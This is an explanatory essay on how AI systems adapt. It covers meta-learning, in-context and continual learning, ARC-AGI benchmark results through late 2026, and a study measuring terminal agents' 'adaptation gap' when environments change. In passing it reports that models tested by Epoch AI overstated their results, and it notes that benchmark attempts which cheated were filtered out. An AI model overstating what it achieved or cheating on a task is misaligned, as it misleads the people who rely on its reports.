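Training pushes the network towards this rule through a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to the side that came up. In those 3,000 cases, a network that ignores the tosses and predicts 1/2 has an average penalty of 0.693. Predicting 3/4, the share of heads so far, lowers it to 0.654, and predicting 2/3 lowers it to 0.637, the least possible. The right answer is already in the training data, because coins that favour heads produce that opening more often. The network can therefore learn the rule without being given the coin's bias or taught probability theory.

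If every coin had a bias of 0.7, the best policy would be to predict 0.7 whatever the tosses showed, and the same outer loop would produce a network that learned nothing from them. The argument therefore depends on the premise about hidden differences.

Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 runs of ten coin tosses. In theory, the network needed to store only the number of heads and tails so far, since their order doesn't matter. That reduces the 2,047 possible histories of up to ten tosses to 66 pairs of counts. When the researchers plotted the network's memory states, the pattern closely resembled the one the theory predicts.

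The network is learning from experience here, but it is hardly coping with anything it was not prepared for. There are only 1,024 possible runs of ten tosses, and the training would have included almost all of them, so a table of stored predictions could have done as well. The network also needed a million tosses to learn a rule that can be written in one line. Ortega and colleagues acknowledged that the outer loop can be very resource-intensive.

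Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four games in which an agent chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs and must decide how long to keep trying the one that looks worse. The researchers chose tasks for which they could calculate the best possible policy, and the trained networks behaved almost exactly like it. In two examples, networks trained on runs of 20 steps also performed well on runs of 30. A lookup table is a less plausible explanation for this result, because 30 coin tosses have about a billion possible sequences.

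Mikulik and colleagues also compared the two kinds of agent internally by translating the memory states of one into those of the other. The optimal agent could reproduce a network's outputs almost exactly. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the networks distinguished histories that require the same prediction, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. The researchers warned that in harder tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may fail to find it.

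### From coins to language models

Ortega and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to adapt even when its training data is one long stream that nobody has sorted into tasks. An agent with finite memory must keep returning to some of the same states, and the stretches between returns work like separate tasks. They added that developers can't easily control what an agent learns to learn this way.

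A language model trains on many kinds of text, from chemists' lab reports to Portuguese recipes, and it predicts the next word better if it works out which kind it is reading. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which presented GPT-3, introduced the term in-context learning for the ability that results from this training. When a user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, the model does the next one better, with its weights unchanged.

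*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the examples in a prompt as activating the right part of what the model already knows. On this view, a model that sees three English words with their French translations learns only that the user wants French. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reserves the term "true" in-context learning for tasks that were not in training, and this is the kind that matters for adaptivity.

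### How far the inner loop reaches

If a conjurer makes a coin alternate between heads and tails, a network that follows the coin rule exactly will predict heads with a probability of 6/12 after five of each, and it will keep predicting about 1/2 for as long as the pattern continues. A child would notice the pattern, but the network learned in training to ignore the order of the tosses. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), such agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, and they don't become more careful when they lack knowledge.

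Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how varied the training has to be. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied each of ten numbers by a fixed weight and added the results. The ten weights can be pictured as an arrow in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only on rules whose arrows lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then gave the trained models 50 examples of a rule outside that range.

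When the angle was less than about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on rules like those in training. Above that, they did about equally well on all rules, even those that pointed the opposite way. This is real generalization, but in ten dimensions about 94% of all arrows lie within 120 degrees. Adding noise to the examples raised the threshold to about 135 degrees, which covers more than 99%.

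A perfect Bayesian predictor would have failed outside its training range, because it assigns zero probability to rules outside that range and can only choose the nearest rule within it. The networks generalized further because training had not made them optimal for that range. But when given only a few examples of a familiar kind of rule, the narrowly trained networks beat a standard general method. So the close match with the optimal agent that Mikulik and colleagues found suggests good performance on familiar kinds of task, but is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones.

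In a simplified network, variety in training can improve or harm performance, depending on how well the training tasks match those in the test. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) shows this by deriving an exact formula for the network's errors.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 1,899 tasks that depend on new information, such as the legal system of a fictional country. Experts wrote the tasks and the 500 long documents that contain this information. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so nearly every success with them must have come from information in the context. With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was only 11.8% in the hardest category, which includes finding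 a law in experimental data. These results are about a year old, and all ten models are older than the current flagships.

Taking in new information may be easier for a language model than using it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open-weight models form internal representations of meanings newly introduced in a prompt, but have trouble using them in simple tasks. The best closed models could not reliably use such new patterns either.

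*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) explains how an agent might manage a task that could never have come up in training. The agent may be able to divide the task into familiar steps, even though it can't infer the whole task from examples. For instance, there may be no training text about getting insulin to Ward 4 while builders occupy the main corridor, but plenty about checking a floor plan, calling a lift and asking a nurse for a door code. The novelty is then in the combination of steps, as in the building with 40 doors. This method wouldn't work for a task with a step unlike anything in training.

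### When the context runs out

What a model learns in its context disappears when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

A model's context is also limited. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a context of a million tokens. If a hospital cart ran on such a model and each delivery added 2,000 tokens to its log, 100 deliveries a day would fill the context in five days. The cart would then have to drop its oldest records or summarize them. A summary keeps only what seemed useful when it was written, so if a corridor closes on the first Monday of every month, the cart may discard the dates before it has enough of them to show the pattern.

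Freezing a model's weights protects what it learned in training from being overwritten during use, but does not protect anything it learns later.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Writing new knowledge into the weights, the obvious solution, tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it is no less of a problem in modern language models.

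Even a system with only two weights can lose an ability when it trains on new data. Suppose a cart predicts its delay by adding one number of minutes if the lift is busy and another if visitors are in the building. At first the two always occur together and cause a delay of 10 minutes, so the cart learns 5 for each. Then come several weeks with a busy lift, no visitors and no delay, and the cart corrects its number for the lift to 0. When the visitors return, it predicts 5 minutes instead of 10. The values 0 and 10 would have fitted both periods, but the cart's number for visitors stayed at 5 because there were no visitors in the later data.

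If the cart had mixed some old days in with the new ones, it would have found 0 and 10. Researchers call this replay. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes two other approaches. One limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, as DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation did in 2017. The other adds new capacity for new skills.

Such methods already work in some narrow settings. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance. The factory data covered 25 product configurations over five years, and the machines produced too much data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning, which adds new knowledge during use while preserving the old, improved predictions and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

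A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by training a network to distinguish between two categories of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network then trained on a long series of other pairs, each time continuing from the same weights. Early in the series, it classified 89% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th pair, its accuracy had fallen to 77%, about the same as a simple linear model.

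The network had become worse at learning. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because each test covered only the current pair. Continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values largely prevented the decline by giving the network fresh units to learn with. These networks were far smaller than today's language models, so the percentages don't apply to them. But the experiment shows that continuing ordinary training does not guarantee that an agent will keep adapting.

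### Continual learning in late 2026

In 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026 and still has a fixed knowledge cutoff, in June. It can use later information only if that information is in its context.

Developers have mostly given their systems better notes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a chatbot that remembers a user's name is looking it up, and its weights don't change. *When Memories Get Good* compares these notes to the summaries a model writes when its context is nearly full, since both pass compressed information to a later session. The post predicted that such methods would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without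 any theoretical breakthrough.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how much current systems gain from experience. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have cryptic names. It can explore with up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, formats and table names change, so some of what the system has learned becomes false.

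To separate learning from prior ability, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its history and once starting fresh on every problem. A system that averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, where the maximum is 1, has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best result across the benchmark's six fields was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context.

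Specialized memory systems did worse. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%, and a system that maintained a "playbook" of lessons gained 8.6% at the highest cost of any. Models often kept wrong conclusions they had reached early, even when feedback contradicted them. The test predates the autumn's new models, but it gives a reason to doubt that storing more notes is enough, since the system also has to detect when a note is out of date.

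Researchers also continue to work on changing the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models on invented facts. Training on a bare statement of a fact mostly produced models that could recite it but not use it. Varied restatements reduced the gap between reciting and using from 27.4 to 5.4 percentage points. In late 2025, Google presented Nested Learning, a design in which some parts of a network change faster than others. Gabe Goodhart of IBM thought it might reduce interference between old and new learning, but said it did not solve forgetting. He also pointed out that customers rely on a model's behavior staying the same from day to day.

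Some companies do update weights after release. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has retrained its Composer model on records of customers' sessions, releasing new versions as often as every five hours. Much of this process is automatic, but people designed the reward and decide which sessions to learn from. As with the retrained hospital cart, how much of the adaptation can be credited to the model depends on how much of their work is specific to each new demand.

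### Does a model with frozen weights adapt?

*Teaching AI to learn* describes learning as "the thing that happens when a model updates its weights". By that definition, a released model doesn't learn, so nothing it does in a conversation could count as adaptation.

Sutton similarly objected, in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that language models don't learn from their ordinary interactions with the world, as people and animals do throughout their lives. He had given a deeper reason in 2024, when he and Khurram Javed argued that the world is vastly larger than any agent. An agent therefore can't hold a good response to everything, however long it trains, so it does better to keep learning about the part of the world it is in now.

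This is a strong argument for learning during use, but it doesn't establish where in the system the learning must happen. The coin network's weights are frozen, yet its predictions improve with every toss. Mikulik and colleagues say that a network with fixed weights and a changing memory "can be seen as an adaptive policy". The carts that followed the rule "If a route failed yesterday, try another" were an earlier example. A network that does update its weights also follows a fixed rule, its training algorithm, and one could describe its weights as a large memory that the algorithm reads and writes.

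*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines learning without referring to weights. It treats any agent as a function from its history to its next action, and learning as a search through a chosen set of basic behaviours. Some agents eventually settle on one behaviour, while others keep searching. A problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop searching.

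In a hospital with three routes, the basic behaviours might be "always use route 1", "always use route 2" and "always use route 3". If closures keep moving, the best cart will switch among these forever, and a frozen network that reads its own log could do so. But if "use whichever route worked most recently" is also a basic behaviour, a cart that follows this rule from the first day has nothing left to search for, even though it makes exactly the same deliveries. So whether an agent never stops learning depends partly on which behaviours one treats as basic, and the definition alone isn't enough to determine whether a frozen model is a learner.

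*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* raises a different objection, that a large model can't change its structure to suit a problem. A transformer remains a transformer even when the problem suits a decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions. This is true of the network, but an agent with access to a computer can write and run a program that builds a decision tree, then use its answers. The structure that adapts is then outside the weights, much as a person can keep directions in a notebook instead of memorizing them.

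A person with anterograde amnesia who learns a new card game in an afternoon has adapted to it, even if she has to start again the next day. A frozen model likewise adapts within its context, to the extent that it copes with things its training did not prepare it for. It cannot respond to experience that has left no trace in its context or its notes.

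## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

A high score on an ordinary exam is weak evidence that a frozen model can adapt within its context, because its training data may have contained the answers. Chollet tried to rule out this explanation by giving each ARC puzzle its own rule and too few examples for long practice during the test. He also limited the puzzles to core knowledge. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains, a task in English would put anyone who didn't know English at a disadvantage, however good they were at learning.

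The designers also look for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. This makes the tests good at exposing machines' weaknesses, but machines score low at launch partly because the tasks were chosen this way. A designer who looked for tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as puzzles in four dimensions, could produce a test on which people did worse.

### One puzzle from start to finish

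An ARC puzzle consists of pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a puzzle typically has two to six solved pairs, each with a "before" grid and an "after" grid. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to draw the "after" grid.

Suppose the first pair starts with a red shape of three cells on the left and a blue shape of five cells on the right, and only the blue shape remains. The rule might be to keep the blue shape, the one on the right or the largest. The second pair starts with a green shape of six cells on the left and a blue shape of two cells on the right, and only the green shape remains. That rules out colour and position, but "remove the smallest shape" still works as well as "keep the largest". The third pair starts with shapes of two, four and seven cells, and only the largest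 remains, which rules out "remove the smallest".

The new grid has shapes of three, five, six and nine cells. The solver keeps only the nine-cell shape and has to get every cell of the answer right. Yet "keep every shape with at least five cells" also fits all three examples, and it would leave three shapes in the answer. Most people never consider that rule. As the no free lunch theorem implies, the examples alone don't determine which rule is right, so the solver must share the designer's sense of which rules are natural.

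ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but required more steps, such as applying several rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stands for. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. Chollet and colleagues report that two to ten people tried each puzzle and that at least two people without special training solved it. So people as a group can solve every puzzle, but a typical person might not solve them all.

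### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which one key turns a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner, and that the container has to be lined up first.

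Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that a player sometimes wins by luck, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. This makes ARC-AGI-3 a dynamic test in Legg and Hutter's sense, whereas an ARC puzzle is a single problem. The designers ran programs that pressed keys at random for a million steps to make sure nobody could win the later levels by accident.

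The designers also checked that the games differed. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test based on program length. If two games each need a 400-line solution program, but a single program of 400 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too similar. This is a sensible check on the collection, but it can't show that a game is new to a particular model, because its developers may have trained it on games the designers have never seen.

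The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person playing for the first time. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation squares the ratio of the person's actions to the agent's. If a person needs 10 actions for a level and the agent needs 20, the agent gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. At launch there was no bonus for using fewer actions than the person.

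Later levels count more. In a game with three levels weighted 1, 2 and 3, an agent that matched the person on the first level, took twice as many actions on the second and never finished the third would score (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0)/6, or 25%.

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* used a more lenient baseline, the median of those who completed the level. The choice of baseline can't explain most of the rise in scores since March. A baseline that allowed twice as many actions would at most quadruple a score, from 0.4% to 1.6%, for example.

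### From 3% to 96%, and from under 1% to 100%

In May 2025, Chollet and others reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the test of that name. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Smaller systems also improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in ARC Prize's annual competition reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The winning systems can run without an internet connection.

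Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Some models have two scores because the foundation now tests them with both a set-up that is the same for every model and one that uses features from the model's developer.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Developer's features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
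| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The 79% for Fable 5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), while Faisal gives 81.2%. The foundation's results page lists the model at 97.7% without naming the set-up, but that is too high to be from the standard one. The ranking also depends on the set-up, since Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one, whichever figure is right, and Astra leads on the other.

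With OpenAI's features, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to people. Participants received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. That gave them a reason to finish games but not to limit their actions, so they may have used more than they needed.

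People did better than Astra on cost, which reverses the ranking. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set the foundation uses for such tests. A person cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### How much did the set-up do?

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's features also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense older context. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with these features and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without them.

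But the features contain nothing about any particular game, unlike the hand-written strategies that had helped Claude Opus 4.6 in one game. A cart that an engineer has given a better memory still has to find its own detours. It therefore seems fair to count the memory as part of the agent and credit the agent with adapting. The standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model decides what to write down, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to win the games that way.

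Better memory can't explain the whole rise either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI tested Sol in its own set-up, with retained reasoning and condensed context. Sol still scored far below the 99.9% that Astra later reached. Astra also did much better on the standard set-up, without the extra memory, scoring 62.7% compared with Sol's 7.8% about two months earlier.

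### Did developers buy the skill again?

A second explanation is that the models gained the skill because developers trained them for this class of task, as the foundation believes happened with its first two tests.

Cognizant's researchers trained a very small network, with 75 million parameters, from scratch on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, so a score like that doesn't require general intelligence. It solved only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have the same format but are harder. One would expect such a steep drop from a narrow skill. GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops much less, from 98.5% to 95.8%, but that doesn't prove its skill is general, because OpenAI could have trained it for both tests.

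For ARC-AGI-3, the best evidence comes from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have guessed them from the opening screen using prior knowledge. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the same genre.

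Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the familiar puzzle may not test novelty at all and that the bad result could be isolated. Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 in some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a much lower total. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though they were much smaller. This is good evidence that the jump on ARC-AGI-3 overstated the improvement in Opus 5, but it doesn't show that the improvement was confined to one kind of game. The evidence also concerns a model from July, and the largest gains came later.

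### Did capability bring adaptivity with it?

The third explanation is that models became better at learning unfamiliar games because their reasoning, memory and planning improved in general. Records of how the models played give this explanation some support.

In spring 2026, the foundation examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The models often noticed what a single action did but failed to combine such observations. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 knew by its sixth step that one key turned the container and another poured, yet it never worked out what to do with them. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, so their prior knowledge made them worse at adapting. GPT-5.5 thought a game about key combinations might be Breakout, the arcade game with a paddle and bricks, and played it that way.

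GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, kept compact notes of where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. In a separate test, the foundation let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it observed, which Cart A could not do.

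The second and third explanations overlap. A developer who trains a model on thousands of invented games is running an outer loop like the one that taught a network to predict coins. The resulting agent may actually learn new games as it plays them. If it does, the training has produced adaptivity, though how far that adaptivity extends is still an open question.

Testers could check whether a gain reflects general improvement or training for one kind of game by adding tasks that are progressively less like the original test. If a new model gained 60 points on ARC-AGI-3, 55 on board games with strange rules and 50 on operating an unfamiliar laboratory instrument, general improvement would be the better explanation. Gains of 60, 15 and 2 would suggest training for one kind of game. The tasks would have to be comparably difficult, and examples of the added tasks would have to stay unpublished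 until testing.

An agent's first few moves can also help show whether it has practised a kind of game before. An agent new to the genre should try things, make some wrong predictions and correct them, while a practised one may know the rules from the start. Developers could provide the strongest evidence by training two models that are identical except that one has seen no puzzle games, and comparing how quickly they learn. Testers can also give old and new models the same memory features, to separate the effect of the set-up from that of the model.

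The current games all have deterministic rules and fixed goals, so they can't show how far the adaptivity extends. ARC Prize acknowledges this limitation and does not consider Astra's score to be proof of AGI. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Learning from research experiments

AI research already provides unfamiliar tasks. A researcher runs an experiment, learns from the result and decides what to try next, often without knowing whether a solution exists. Two tests from October 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how well models do this.

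In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions, so the results depended mainly on the model's judgment. Compared with the best attempt at each task by 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

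*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' reports also overstated their results.

Both results can be true, because one concerns efficiency and the other concerns how far the models got. Suppose the human method raises a score from 50 to 60. A model that stops at 51.5 has made 15% of that gain, even if it used less than half the computing power an expert would have used to get that far. The same difficulty arose with the two students whose ranking depended on whether the threshold was 90% or 99%.

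The human standards also differed. TasteVal's experts worked on assigned tasks, whereas Epoch chose a method already known to work. Many researchers may have tried other ideas that failed, so matching the one who succeeded is harder than matching a typical researcher. The models also came out at different times, Fable 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September, which is a long gap if efficiency doubles every three months.

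Epoch also tested two newer models, which did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. Once a discovery is in the training data, testers need a more recent one to test for novelty.

Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty because there is no answer to store. Faisal reports that the foundation's team said the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, such as planning and exploration. The proof is far stronger evidence of capability on a new problem than any puzzle score. It is harder to interpret as evidence of adaptivity, because Claude brought a vast knowledge of mathematics and worked with a person, and ARC's designers try to exclude both kinds of help.

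### The claim that general intelligence is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks published their *Nature* commentary early in 2026, before most of these results appeared. They concluded from the range and quality of what AI systems could do that the systems are already generally intelligent. They also pointed out that general intelligence can't require perfection, since no person is perfect.

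One objection is that such performance may reflect training more than intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge of a field and training can check their answers exactly, while human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". The claim about humans is too strong. A cardiologist reasons better about hearts than about bridges, and could not diagnose much without years of study. More plausibly, people need less knowledge than models do before they can reason well about something new.

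ARC-AGI-3 seemed to provide a stronger objection. Soon after the commentary appeared, every leading model scored below 1% on the benchmark's games, which people could learn in minutes without instructions. Anyone who thinks general intelligence includes learning unfamiliar things had good reason to reject the commentary's conclusion at the time. By November, the games no longer supported that objection to the newest models. A critic can still object that the games are too simple and predictable to represent the world, but then the failures in March should not have carried much weight either.

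## An experiment that changes the environment and keeps the task

ARC's designers look for tasks that are new to a model. A tester can also start with a task the model already does well and change something in the environment, as the builders did with Cart A. The model then gets two scores for the same task, one with its usual method available and one without.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), of the University of Illinois and Microsoft Research, made this comparison in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They studied agents that work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer.

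Suppose an agent has to write a file to a folder. The instructions don't mention permissions, and the agent assumes that it can write there. The researchers then make the folder read-only without telling the agent. The goal and the program that grades the result stay the same. When its usual command fails, the agent has to find out why and finish the task by any legitimate method, such as restoring write access.

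### How the researchers make and check the changes

A change picked at random might make no difference to the agent or might make the task impossible, so Singh and colleagues start from successful runs. GPT-5.5 attempts each ordinary task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, GPT-5.5 lists the assumptions behind its attempts and proposes changes that would each break one of them. A change can affect what the agent sees, which tools it has, what it may do or how commands behave.

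GPT-5.5 then builds the altered environment and writes a solution for it. The researchers keep the altered task only if this solution works, the original solution fails, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight fresh attempts. A further check rejects the task if any attempt cheated or succeeded without adapting.

In one of the resulting tasks, the agent has to start a server in the background, but the usual command for this, nohup, no longer works. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another run, it kept using nohup and failed.

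Some changes produce no error message. In another task, the agent has to count the errors and warnings in log files, but the researchers have saved the files in a different text encoding so that an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the files after getting zeros and then found the right counts. In another, GPT-5.5, generally the stronger model, repeated its searches and reported zeros.

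### The adaptation gap

The adaptation gap is an agent's success rate on the familiar tasks minus its success rate on the changed ones. Singh and colleagues measured it for seven models on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections, with five attempts at each task. The average success rate fell by 30.7 percentage points on the first collection (from 84.1% to 53.4%), by 26.0 on the second and by 16.5 on the third. The table gives the results for the first collection. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

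| Model | Familiar tasks | Changed tasks | Gap | Share of success kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |

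These drops don't measure how much worse agents do when real software changes. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 for changes that would trip up a weaker or less careful agent, and discarded changes that left the original solution working. They chose the final pairs to cover a range of difficulty. A different selection would have produced a larger or smaller average gap.

The changes targeted GPT-5.5's assumptions, but they were usually relevant to other models too. With every model, the agent used the changed part of the environment in at least 90% of runs.

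### Does competence predict adaptation?

Singh and colleagues conclude that success on familiar tasks does not reliably predict adaptation. Their best example is GPT-5.4-mini, which was slightly ahead of Kimi-2.6 on the familiar tasks but almost 13 points behind it on the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also swapped places.

But their own table shows a fairly close relationship. A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for identical orderings through 0 for no relationship to −1 for opposite ones. To calculate it for the first collection, rank the seven models on each kind of task, square the difference between each model's two ranks, and add up the squares. The sum is 12, so the correlation is

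$$1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{7 \times (7^2 - 1)} \approx 0.79$$

The same calculation gives 1.00 for the second collection and 0.89 for the third. None of these correlations appears in the paper.

Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because an agent that can't do a task at all will rarely do it with an obstacle added. The share of its success that a model keeps is a stricter test, since a weak model could keep all of its few successes. This share also rises with familiar-task success, with correlations of 0.64, 0.93 and 0.86, so the more competent models usually lost a smaller share of their successes. The request for changes that trip up weaker agents may have strengthened this pattern, and seven models are too few for a precise estimate.

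The correlation also depends on including weak models. The best four on the first collection have familiar scores within eight points of one another, and among them the rank correlation is zero. The familiar score would be a good guide to whether a leading model or a poor one would cope better with a change, but little help in choosing between two leading models.

### Finding out what changed

A changed task may be harder because it takes more work, even for an agent that knows what is wrong. To separate this from the difficulty of discovering the change, Singh and colleagues reran the first collection and told the agents exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it. For example, if a model's score falls from 90% to 60% and the warning raises it to 81%, the warning has recovered 21 of the 30 lost points, or 70%. In the experiment, the warning recovered an average of 71.7% of the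 lost points, and the seven models ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%.

Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing about the change in advance. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that an agent knows about the change, as a warned agent does. The extra losses without a warning are evidence that adapting involves more than acting well after a known change.

Agents without the warning usually noticed that something was wrong. A judge based on GPT-5.5 reviewed their runs step by step and found that GPT-5.5 recognized the change in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok. Grok also retried a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

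The difference in revision is slightly less informative than it looks. The judge counted a revision only if it got past the obstacle, so an agent credited with one had already solved much of the problem. The difference in diagnosis is better evidence of where Grok went wrong, though the judge, GPT-5.5, was in effect assessing its own runs as well as a competitor's.

Grok also ran without extended reasoning, while GPT-5.5 ran at high effort. This matters because GPT-5.4-mini gained 9 points on familiar tasks and 20 on changed ones when the researchers raised its effort from low to high. But more reasoning didn't always help. Kimi-2.6 did worse on changed tasks at high effort than at medium, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest gap in the first collection with its reasoning switched off.

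### What training changed

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on terminal tasks using two methods, GRPO and ECHO. In GRPO, the model attempts each task many times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. ECHO adds training to predict what the terminal will display. The scores below are for the first collection, whose test tasks the model had not trained on, and the shares are again calculated from the paper's figures.

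| Training | Familiar tasks | Changed tasks | Gap | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of this training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
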